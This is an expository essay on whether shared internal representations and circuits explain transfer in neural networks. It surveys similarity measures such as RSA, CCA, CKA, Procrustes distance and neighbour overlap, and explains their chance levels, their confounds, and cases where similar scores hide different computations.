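# Similarity of Internal Representations and Circuits as an Explanation of Transfer in Neural Networks

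## Transfer, and the claim that shared internals explain it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts through repeated small corrections. Training a network on one kind of problem often changes how well it handles another kind, an effect called transfer. Researchers commonly explain transfer by saying that the network uses the same internal machinery for both. A small arithmetic experiment illustrates the claim. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network on subtraction problems with numbers of up to 32 digits and, in the same run, on addition problems with numbers of up to 16 digits. The network could then add numbers longer than any in its addition problems, which networks trained only on the addition problems mostly could not do.

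Addition and subtraction are two domains. A domain is a kind of input or task on which people train or test a network, so French text and legal questions count as well. If A is the domain of the extra training and B the domain of the test, then

transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A) − (score on B without training on A).

Transfer is positive if this number is above zero and negative if it is below. If it is so close to zero that chance could explain it, there is no transfer. Long subtraction transferred positively to long addition, but Cai and colleagues saw no transfer when they replaced the subtractions with a task that only copied the first number.

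Most work on transfer starts with a network already trained on a large amount of general text or images, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The arithmetic network is an exception, because it started from random weights and was trained on both domains together. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine language models on one benchmark in one language at a time, then retested them after each round on four benchmarks in eleven languages. Scores on combinations of benchmark and language other than the one used for training rose by 0.89 percentage points on average, and increased in 59.7% of cases. The researchers counted a drop of at least one point as harm, which occurred in 7.1% of cases when only the language changed and 11.4% when only the task changed. The median change was half a point or less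 in every group. Fine-tuning on one task and language therefore usually has little effect on performance elsewhere, and an explanation of transfer has to account for this as well as for the gains and losses.

### What counts as an internal

The arithmetic network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. It processes a sequence of tokens, which here are mostly single digits, through six layers, or stages of computation that run one after another. An activation is the number that one unit in a layer produces for a particular input. Together, the activations that an input produces at a layer are its representation there. For the input 57 + 68, for example, the representation at layer three has 384 numbers for each token. The readout is the later part of the network, which turns that representation into an output, in this case the digits of the answer.

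Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information from one position in the sequence to another. In an addition problem, it might fetch the two digits that belong in the same column. The MLP block transforms the information at each position separately, so it might turn the two fetched digits into their sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's internal state as a running total, in which the state after a layer equals the state before it plus the contributions of the heads and the MLP block. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can remove one and see what depends on it, a procedure called ablation.

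A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in the space of activations. One feature might be "this column produces a carry", and the same direction might also mark a borrow in subtraction. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the presence of the property and be causally relevant to what the network does with it. A circuit is a small set of connected components that causes a behaviour, such as a head that fetches digits, an MLP block that sums them and another head that passes the carry along.

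### The argument in four premises

With these terms the popular explanation becomes an argument that one can check step by step.

1. The network processes domains A and B with some of the same internals.
2. Training on A changes those shared internals.
3. The changed internals affect the outputs on B.
4. The effect on B is in the helpful direction.

Conclusion: B improves because the internals are shared.

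In the arithmetic case, a single attention head might fetch matching digits for both addition and subtraction. Training on long subtractions would teach it to find matching digits across a greater distance. Because addition relies on the same head, the model would then have the reach it had lacked for long additions. This explanation is plausible, but any part of it could be false even if the rest is true.

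Most similarity studies test only premise 1, the sharing itself, by comparing representations or counting the components that two circuits have in common. Even this premise is harder to establish than it looks, because some sharing is nearly universal. A case study of the language model Llama-3.2-3B in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks studied, 14 of them MLP blocks. Components that serve every task cannot explain why subtraction helps addition and copying does not. A whole MLP block is also a coarse unit, so two tasks can rely on different features inside one block and still count as sharing it. A low count is inconclusive too, since experiments in *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) show that circuits with few neurons in common can sometimes use each other's internal states.

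Testing premise 2 requires comparing the network before and after training on A, and looking at the shared parts in particular. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) examines four language models fine-tuned on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The layers that changed most were largely not the layers that held most of the components important for the task. So even if some parts are shared and the network changed a lot, it does not follow that the shared parts are what changed. The premise could still be true, because a small change to a crucial head may matter more than a large change elsewhere.

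The sharing may have existed before the training on A, or the training may have produced it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on entity tracking (keeping account of which object is where in a text) in which fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the network already had. That fits the four premises as they stand. The arithmetic network had no mechanism for either operation at first, so whatever it shares between them arose in the same run as the transfer, and a similarity score taken at the end cannot show whether one led to the other. Only sharing that exists before the training can help forecast transfer in advance.

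Testing premise 3 requires intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to network internals. The lowest rung is association, or whether X goes with Y. The second is intervention, or whether changing X changes Y. The third is the counterfactual, or whether Y would have been different in this particular case if X had been. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. A similarity score shows only association. Ablation is an intervention, but it is easy to read too much into the result. If removing a head ruins addition, then addition depends on that head, but this would be true even if training on subtraction had never improved addition. A more informative experiment restores the shared components to their state before training on task A, or freezes them during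 that training, and checks whether the gain on task B disappears.

The word "because" makes the conclusion a counterfactual claim, since it implies that this network would not have improved without the sharing. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An experimenter can instead train many networks with the shared parts free and many with those parts frozen, and compare the averages. Many networks are needed because, in the arithmetic experiment, those that differed only in their random starting weights varied widely in how well they did the longer additions.

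A similarity score supports premise 4 least well, because it doesn't distinguish help from harm and is the same in both directions. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) generated eight types of task from one collection of neuroscience papers, which kept the subject matter roughly constant, and fine-tuned models on different mixtures of them. In the largest Qwen3 model tested, replacing an average task type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions (questions that need several facts in combination) by 5.3 percentage points. Replacing an average task type with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. A single similarity score for the two tasks cannot predict both results. Li and colleagues report a more serious problem for the popular explanation, which is that fine-tuning on one task could damage a different kind of task when the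 two shared many important components. Sharing, change and effect may all have been present in that case, but the effect was harmful.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

"Similar representations" can refer to one network processing two domains or to two networks processing the same inputs. Premise 1 is about the first case, but the standard similarity measures were built for the second. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which feeds the same list of inputs to both networks and compares the resulting activations input by input. This works equally well for two layers of one network. Two domains, however, have no common list of inputs. If the domains are addition and subtraction, for example, it is unclear which subtraction corresponds to 57 + 68. A researcher has to choose the pairing, perhaps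 by changing only the sign or, when the domains are languages, by translating each sentence, and the similarity score depends partly on that choice.

*Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019), an early use of similarity to forecast transfer, compared separate networks trained on different visual tasks. The more similar two networks were, the better the transfer between their tasks. This is useful for choosing a network to start from, but the networks do not share internals in the sense of the argument above, because no component of one is a component of the other.

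The gap between the two comparisons is even wider for circuits. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so the third head in one network need not correspond to the third head in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which circuits in different networks might count as the same: function, position, the point in training at which they appear, relations to other components, and geometry. Circuits can match in some of these respects and not in others. Trott tracked heads that attend to the preceding token during the training of small language models with different random starting weights. The heads appeared at about the same point in every run, after roughly two billion tokens of text, but their positions were less consistent.

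A fine-tuned network inherits the components of the original, and comparing the two on the same inputs is the natural way to examine premise 2. High similarity between addition and subtraction within one network is evidence that they share internals, but high similarity between the network before and after fine-tuning counts against the explanation, because it suggests that little changed and leaves less for the shared internals to explain.

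### Predicting transfer and explaining it

A measure can predict an outcome reliably without identifying its cause. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The overlap between each model's circuit for digits and its circuits for words fell in the same order, and models with more overlap in English tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). When a model barely used its digit circuit on a problem in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. These measures predict accuracy well, but the researchers did not train the models on one format and test them on the other, so the study did not test premise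 2. They write that they "cannot yet say why" overlap and accuracy go together. The two might have a common cause, such as more English text in the original training.

An internal feature can even suppress the behaviour it predicts. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required the brackets to be properly nested. On new strings where the rules disagreed, some networks followed the first and some the second. The presence of attention heads that tracked nesting violations, which could be detected using the training data alone, predicted which networks would follow the nesting rule. The researchers then made every head spread its attention evenly over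 the preceding tokens. In networks with one kind of these heads, accuracy by the nesting rule fell, as expected if the heads implemented the rule. In networks with another kind, accuracy rose because those heads had been suppressing use of the rule.

The bracket networks are a small example of a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers train a model to behave well in some settings and need to know whether the behaviour will hold in others. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that testing alone cannot settle this, because two networks with equal performance in training can compute their answers in different ways and give different answers on new inputs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shares this concern, and its *Learning Theory* research agenda includes the open problem of when networks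 that appear aligned in training stop being aligned in new situations. A good predictor may be enough to warn developers of such failures, and the violation-tracking heads would have served as one. But a developer who strengthened all such heads to make more networks follow the nesting rule might well have ended up with fewer that did.

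## Measuring how similar two representations are

Testing premise 1, that a network handles two domains with some of the same internals, requires a measure of how similar two representations are, and researchers have not agreed on one. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues define 53 measures for comparing networks by their representations or outputs, and warn that different representational measures can give materially different results for the same pair of networks. The best-known representational measures fall into five families.

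All five measures turn two tables of activations into one number. For the first table, the researcher feeds n inputs to a network and records the activations at one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The researcher then usually subtracts each column's average so that every column averages zero. The second table holds the activations of another layer, or another network, for the same n inputs in the same order.

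An example with three inputs shows how differently the measures behave. Representation X has a single unit, whose activations on the three inputs are −1, 0 and 1. Representation Z has two units. The first is X's unit multiplied by a number *a*, so its activations are −*a*, 0 and *a*. The second has activations 1, −2 and 1. Suppose the task is to pick out the middle input with a linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of the units with a threshold. This is possible from Z, however large *a* is, by using the second unit. It isn't possible from X, because the middle input's activation lies between the other two. A nonlinear readout could do it from X, since the three activations are all different.

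### Five families of measure

Neuroscientists devised representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare sets of measurements such as brain recordings. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of inputs within X, does the same within Z, and correlates the two lists:

RSA(X, Z) = correlation between the distances in X and the distances in Z.

In X the three distances are 1, 1 and 2. In Z with a = 1 they are 3.16, 3.16 and 2, so the pair farthest apart in X is the closest pair in Z, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is −1. With a = 3 the distances in Z are 4.24, 4.24 and 6, and the correlation is +1. When RSA uses straight-line distances, the score stays the same under rotation, which is any re-mixing of the units that preserves all distances between inputs, and under scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same number. Other distance measures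 can respond differently to these changes. The original method in neuroscience correlated activity patterns instead, and a rotation can change the score it produces.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures what two representations have in common regardless of scale. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Z's units that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds a second pair that correlates as strongly as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the narrower representation runs out of units. If ρᵢ is the i-th of these correlations and p is the number of units in the narrower representation, then

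CCA(X, Z) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p.

X's only unit correlates perfectly with Z's first unit, so the score is 1 for every a. CCA ignores any invertible linear map, which is any re-mixing and stretching of the units that a later step could undo. One argument for ignoring such maps is that the next layer of a network could absorb one without changing the output. However, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that, barring special cases, a measure with this property gives the same score to every representation that has at least as many units as there are inputs. The example already has this problem, because two centred units can reproduce any centred pattern over three inputs, so CCA would give a score of 1 between Z and any other single-unit representation.

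Two variants of CCA reduce the influence of minor directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first strips each representation down to its principal components, the directions along which the inputs vary most, and keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. It then applies CCA to what remains. In the example it would discard Z's second unit once a reached 18, even though the readout depends on that unit. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps everything but replaces the plain average with a weighted one,

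PWCCA(X, Z) = (α₁ρ₁ + … + αₚρₚ) / (α₁ + … + αₚ),

in which αᵢ reflects how much of X the i-th weighted sum accounts for. The weights come from X alone, so swapping X and Z can change the score.

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) returns to comparing pairs of inputs. For each pair, the researcher multiplies the activations unit by unit and adds up the products, which gives one n-by-n table of similarities for X and another for Z. CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by a term that makes the maximum 1. The same number comes from comparing units instead of inputs:

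CKA(X, Z) = ‖ZᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖ZᵀZ‖).

Here ZᵀX is the table of products between each unit of Z and each unit of X, summed over the inputs, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. X's unit has a product of 2 with itself, 2a with Z's first unit and 0 with the second. Z's units have products of 2a² and 6 with themselves and 0 with each other. The score is therefore 4a² / (2√(4a⁴ + 36)), which simplifies to a² / √(a⁴ + 9). It is 0.32 for a = 1 and 0.95 for a = 3.

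So a CKA of 0.95 doesn't mean that two representations share 95% of their content. In both cases Z holds a feature that X lacks, and the score rises only because the feature they share has larger activations. Kornblith and colleagues explain this by showing that linear CKA resembles a version of CCA that weights each pair of principal directions by how much variance the two directions carry. Duplicating the shared feature has the same effect as scaling it, so nine identical units with activations −1, 0 and 1 would raise the score exactly as much as one such unit multiplied by three. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes more generally that unequal scaling, duplicated units and redundant features all alter raw linear CKA, so even representations that align exactly, in the sense the paper defines, may not score highly.

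Kornblith and colleagues regard sensitivity to scale as an advantage. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, makes its fastest progress along directions of high variance, so stretching a representation changes what a network learns from it. This matters for transfer, which is an effect of training, because a low-variance feature may contribute little after a short round of fine-tuning even if a readout could in principle use it. CCA is arguably closer to measuring what a linear readout could extract given enough data and time, while CKA is closer to measuring what a network learns first.

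Procrustes distance treats the inputs as two clouds of points and rotates one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other:

Procrustes(X, Z) = the smallest value of ‖XQ − Z‖ over all rotations and reflections Q.

This measure is a distance, so lower means more similar. X needs a second column of zeros because both representations must have the same number of dimensions. The distance is then 2.45 for a = 1 and 3.74 for a = 3, so the representations become less similar as a grows, whereas under CKA they become more similar. But many researchers first rescale each table to the same overall size. The distance then falls from 1.00 for a = 1 to 0.52 for a = 3, which agrees with CKA.

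Nearest-neighbour overlap drops the distances and keeps only the question of which inputs lie near which. For each input, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in X and in Z and counts how many appear on both lists:

overlap(X, Z) = average over inputs of (neighbours on both lists) / k.

A common variant divides by the number of inputs on at least one of the two lists, which gives the Jaccard index. With k = 1, each list contains only the nearest neighbour. In X, the middle input is the nearest neighbour of both outer inputs. In Z, the outer inputs are each other's nearest neighbours when a = 1, but the middle input is nearest to both when a = 3. The two outer inputs are always tied as the middle input's nearest neighbour. If the researcher breaks this tie the same way each time, the overlap is 0.33 for a = 1 and 1 for a = 3.

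| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | a = 1 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, straight-line distances | yes | yes | no | −1 | 1 |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same directions | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Procrustes distance, raw (lower is closer) | yes | no | no | 2.45 | 3.74 |
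| Procrustes distance, equal sizes (lower is closer) | yes | yes | no | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | yes | yes | no | 0.33 | 1 |

Several of these measures give a perfect score for a = 3, and none of them indicates which representation has the extra feature. Linear regression does, because predicting X from Z explains all of the variance, while predicting Z from X explains 25% for a = 1 and 75% for a = 3. Few studies of networks use regression in this way, though it would be useful for studying transfer, which also has a direction.

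### How researchers chose between them

To support their theoretical case for CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, 15.1% with the better version of SVCCA, 11.1% with PWCCA, and between 1.4% and 10.6% with plain CCA, depending on how one averages the correlations.

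The gap was this wide only for that kind of network. On transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did reasonably well. *ContraSim* (Rahamim and Belinkov, 2023) later ran the same test on text and image transformers. CKA identified 72% to 78% of layers and PWCCA 38% to 55%. The paper's own measure trains a small network to give matching layers high scores and other layers low ones. It identified 100% of layers on the dataset it was trained on and 85% to 94% on a different one. Such a measure depends on what the experimenter has declared to be a match, so its success at matching layers is little evidence that it would detect shared processing of two domains.

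Matching layers is also only one possible use of a similarity measure. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) put 24 measures through six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two tests checked whether representations scored as less similar when the networks made different predictions. Three others compared groups of networks trained in ways that should make them differ, such as one group trained on correct labels and another on random labels, and checked whether networks scored as more similar within a group than between groups. The sixth checked whether neighbouring layers of a network scored as more similar than distant ones.

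No measure ranked first in all three domains. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard version of neighbour overlap ranked first for images, Procrustes distance ranked in the top half in all three domains, and RSA and SVCCA did not stand out. Rescaling the tables before computing Procrustes distance changed its results substantially, much as it did in the three-input example.

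The ReSi test most relevant to transfer is about which features a network relies on. The researchers added artificial hints to the training data that always revealed the correct label for some groups of networks and only sometimes did for others. A good measure should separate the groups. With an image network, linear CKA separated them perfectly, scoring 1.00. With BERT, an older language model, on the sentiment of film reviews, it scored only 0.38, against 0.64 for Jaccard overlap. Linear CKA did best on language overall, but in this case it was poor at detecting that two networks used different features. Klabunde and colleagues still recommend CKA, or a related measure called distance correlation, as the default for language models, which seems fair as long as nobody treats the score as a list of shared features.

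### Scores that chance can produce

Two unrelated representations rarely have a CKA of zero. If X and Z each have d units of independent random noise, their linear CKA on n inputs is roughly d / (n + d). The arithmetic network in the previous section has 384 activations per token, so two layers of noise that size would have a CKA of about 0.5 with 384 inputs and about 0.04 with 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which should reduce this inflation but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to a representation, or shuffling to remove the correspondence between inputs, increased ordinary CKA.

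*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) works out the chance level of different similarity measures. For CKA, it grows with d/n, the ratio of the network's width to the number of inputs, and Procrustes distance has the same problem. For neighbour overlap, it is exactly k / (n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, regardless of the network's width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. The common practice of comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting the best match also inflates scores, because the best match expected by chance rises with the number of layers.

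Their remedy works for any measure. The researcher shuffles the rows of one table so that the inputs no longer correspond, recomputes the score, and repeats this a few hundred times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, then

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

When the reported number is the best match over all layers, each round applies the same shuffle to every layer and again records the best match. The three-input example shows why shuffling is needed, because neither of its CKA scores, 0.32 with a = 1 and 0.95 with a = 3, is evidence of a relationship. Three rows can be ordered in only six ways. With a = 1, four of the six orders give 0.79, far above the score for the correct order. With a = 3, the reversed order also gives 0.95, so a random shuffle reaches that score one time in three. The average over all six orders is 0.63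 in both cases.

Calibration has narrowed one well-known claim. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge, even when one network processes images and another text. Gröger and colleagues re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between a pair's linear CKA and its language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that the convergence is local, meaning that networks come to agree on which inputs are neighbours.

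*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes the conclusion. Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap is local and discards distances. To separate these two differences, the paper introduces a measure that also discards distances but covers the whole set of inputs. For each representation, it links all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that the two trees share. This measure also rose with capability, even after calibration. The trend flattened when the lengths of the shared links had to agree too, and neighbour overlap flattened under the equivalent requirement. On this evidence, the representations are similar in which inputs they place together, both locally and across the whole set, but much less similar in the distances between inputs.

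In studies of transfer, the practical danger is comparing scores that have different chance levels. Width is constant within one network, but a researcher may have 5,000 input pairs for one combination of domains and 300 for another, and the smaller sample alone will make the second combination look more similar. Corrected versions of CKA help, but *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) argues that corrections can only reduce the bias of CKA and Procrustes distance, never remove it entirely. It proposes a related distance whose square can be estimated without bias.

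### Two domains have no natural pairs

Every measure described so far compares X and Z by matching their rows in order, so the result depends on how the rows are paired. With a = 1, reordering the rows of X raises CKA from 0.32 to 0.79, although each representation still contains the same activations. For domains such as addition and subtraction, the researcher has to choose the pairs. There are several ways to handle this, and each measures something slightly different.

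One way is to train two networks, one on each domain, and give both the same probe set. Kornblith and colleagues did this with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. They fed both networks the test images from one collection and then those from the other. On both test sets, the two networks' early layers were similar, much more so than those of untrained networks, but their later layers were not. This method pairs the inputs perfectly, but premise 1 is about a single network. The method also requires at least one network to process data it was not trained on.

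Two domains can be compared within one network by using matched items, one from each domain. Translation is the best case because a sentence and its translation express the same content. Rahamim and Belinkov used this to test similarity measures. A measure passes if it scores a sentence's representation in a multilingual model as more similar to that of its translation than to that of a random sentence. They built a similar test from images and captions, using a separate model for each. When they replaced the random sentence or caption with one whose representation closely resembled that of the correct match, the accuracy of the standard measures dropped sharply. This matters for transfer studies because a score that separates a translation from a random sentence may reflect only a shared topic. Most pairs of domains also have no equivalent of a translation, as no legal question corresponds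 to a given arithmetic problem.

A third approach needs no pairs. All activations at one layer of one network have the same axes, so a researcher can find the k principal directions of the activations on domain A, find the k principal directions on domain B, and ask how far the two sets span the same space:

subspace overlap = ‖UₐᵀU_b‖² / k,

where the columns of Uₐ and U_b are the two sets of directions. The score is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, and two random subspaces of a d-dimensional layer score about k/d. There is a catch with language models. Klabunde and colleagues note that models such as BERT often have a few units with much larger averages and variances than the rest. Units that vary a great deal on every kind of text will put the same directions into both sets. And even genuine overlap shows only that both domains vary along a direction. The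 network might use that direction for carries in addition and for something unrelated in legal text.

Sparse autoencoders allow a finer comparison. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation pattern as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The researcher runs both domains through the model, lists the features active on each, and divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Unlike a subspace, a feature often has a meaning that people can check by reading the inputs that activate it. This ratio depends on how active a feature must be to be listed and on how the autoencoder was trained. Features that respond to nearly all text, like the components that serve every task, need to be removed from both lists.

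### When the inputs are already similar

Matching items across domains can also make their representations look similar because of the inputs alone. Suppose a researcher pairs each addition with the subtraction that uses the same digits, so that 57 + 68 goes with 57 − 68. Two additions with similar digits then correspond to two subtractions with similar digits, so the inputs already have the same pattern of similarities in both domains. Any network that largely preserves its input will therefore produce similar-looking representations for the two domains.

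Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed how strong this effect can be in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They took two copies of an image network and added so much random noise to the weights of each that the copies became unrelated random networks. On 20 photographs, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the original network and a fine-tuned copy, which should have much in common, had a CKA of 0.95. Photographs that look alike produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, including random ones.

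Their correction, deconfounded CKA, adds a step before the comparison. CKA starts from a table K of similarities between inputs, as the network represents them. The researcher computes a further table K₀ of similarities between the raw inputs, for example from the pixels, and finds the multiple of K₀ that best fits K. Subtracting it leaves

K′ = K − αK₀,

where α is the fitted multiple. After the same subtraction for the other representation, and a small adjustment that keeps the tables mathematically valid for CKA, the researcher computes CKA on what remains. The corrected score still ignores rotation and scaling. For the two random networks it fell from 0.99 to 0.43, and for the original and its fine-tuned copy from 0.95 to 0.72, which puts the pairs in the right order.

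Cui and colleagues also applied the correction to transfer learning. They fine-tuned an image model on photographs, clip art, sketches and quick drawings, and a multilingual text model on sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, with a separate copy for each domain. They then measured how similar each copy remained to the original model. A copy should change less if its new domain resembles the original one. To measure domain similarity independently, they trained a classifier to tell two domains apart, and counted the domains as similar if the classifier did badly. For images, the correction raised the rank correlation between representational similarity and domain similarity from 0.80 with ordinary CKA to 0.90. For text, where ordinary CKA tended to put the languages in the wrong order, it raised the correlation from −0.36 to 0.92.

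The change for text is striking, but it comes from four languages, with ten fine-tuning runs to make the estimate more stable. The result also concerns how much a network changed on a new domain, not whether its performance improved there or anywhere else. When the researchers tested whether networks with similar representations had similar accuracy on distorted images, the correction raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

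The correction also has limits in deeper layers. It assumes that the similarity of the raw inputs contributes linearly to the similarity of the representations, which is more plausible near the input than many layers later. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues tested whether each measure could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, deconfounded CKA identified every trained pair, while ordinary CKA identified none or 28%, depending on how they made the random networks. By the seventh block, neither measure identified any.

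Deconfounded CKA can also correct too much, because it removes similarity that comes from the inputs whether or not the network uses it. For example, addition and subtraction problems both contain digits, and a head that fetches digits in matching columns may help with both because the inputs look alike. A low corrected score therefore does not rule out that the two domains rely on the same machinery. A high score, corrected or not, reflects only where the inputs lie relative to one another, and two networks can share that arrangement while computing different things.

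## When similar representations hide different computations

A high similarity score does not reliably show that two networks work in the same way, or that one network processes two domains in the same way. A score alone therefore cannot establish premise 1, that the two domains share internals. The clearest tests of this inference use tasks so artificial that the experimenter knows what each network computes. Most of these tests compare separate networks, but they expose faults in the similarity measures themselves, which also affect comparisons of two domains within one network.

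### Simple features dominate the score

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small four-layer MLPs to compute two features of the same input at once, with a separate output for each. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The remaining 27 entries were noise. After training, the networks got both features right on every input in a held-out test set.

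In the last layer before the output, the two features play the same role, because a linear readout only has to separate ones from zeros for each. But predicting the activations from the easy feature's value alone explained over 50% of their total variance, compared with only about 5% for the hard feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and discusses what the experiments imply for neuroscience.

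The hard feature was important to the network despite its small share. Shifting the activations along the direction that encoded it reversed the network's answer about the hard feature on every input without changing any answer about the easy one. Reversing the answers about the easy feature took a larger shift.

A measure that weights features by their variance is barely affected by a low-variance feature. Suppose two networks share the easy feature but compute unrelated hard ones. If the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one in both networks, and nothing else varies, their linear CKA is 10² / (10² + 1²), or 0.99.

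The 2024 experiments used RSA to test whether networks that compute the same features have similar representations. The researchers trained MLPs on different pairs of features, with five networks for each pair, and measured the similarity between networks. Two networks that both computed a pair of odd-or-even sums could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. If similarity followed computation, networks that computed the same two features would score highest, followed by networks with one feature in common. Cosine distance, which compares the angles between activation patterns, gave much the same results. In a related comparison, *Representation biases* found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task, and very different from networks trained only on the hard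 one.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and whatever a network learns first tends to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Hard features can also take several forms inside a network. For example, to detect that exactly one of two entries is 1, a network can combine "at least one" with "not both", or "the first but not the second" with "the second but not the first". These methods produce different intermediate activations. Training on the hard feature first and also counting all the variance connected with its four entries eliminated the gap. So the low similarity between networks trained on the same hard task is partly accurate, since they may reach the same answer by different steps.

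Correcting for the bias is difficult because its direction can change. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and image networks, and also found that features rare in the training data explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. But in one experiment, ResNets, a type of image network, represented the shape of objects more strongly than their colour, although shape was harder to learn. Measures that give every direction equal weight, such as CCA, have a different problem. The output of the two-feature network depends on only two dimensions of its last layer, so most of what these measures compare would have no effect on behaviour.

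In the arithmetic example, addition and subtraction problems share simple properties such as the number of digits. A network could get a high similarity score by representing these properties strongly for both operations, even if it computes carries and borrows with separate circuits. Sparse autoencoders do not fully solve this problem, because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and high-variance features contribute most to that accuracy.

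The same bias may still help similarity scores forecast transfer. In another of the 2024 experiments, the researchers trained new classifiers on the activations of a trained network. The easy and hard features predicted the label equally well, and when both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A score that mostly compares high-variance features could therefore predict transfer reasonably well but explain the mechanism poorly.

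### Different features with the same geometry

The networks in these examples shared at least a simple feature, but two networks can also score as similar when they rely on entirely different properties of the input. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrated this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), using VGG-16, a standard image network, and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained one copy of the network on the ordinary photographs and another on photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the class. The second copy learned to rely on the pixel alone, classifying images perfectly with it and performing near chance without it.

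Dujmović and colleagues positioned the ten pixels so that if the ordinary network represented two classes close together, the pixels for those classes were also close together in the image. On test images with the pixels, the RSA score between the two networks came close to the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's geometry, or when the test images had no pixels. They call this false resemblance a mimic effect. They produced it again with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, where networks that relied on a small patch in each image matched the brain data as well as networks trained on normal photographs did.

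Nobody places pixels this way in a real dataset, but according to the paper, real categories form hierarchies that can have the same effect. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from aeroplanes in all three. A network that used only shape and a network that used only texture could therefore both place cats near dogs and far from aeroplanes. This is a plausible source of high scores on ordinary photographs, though the pixel experiments do not establish how common it is.

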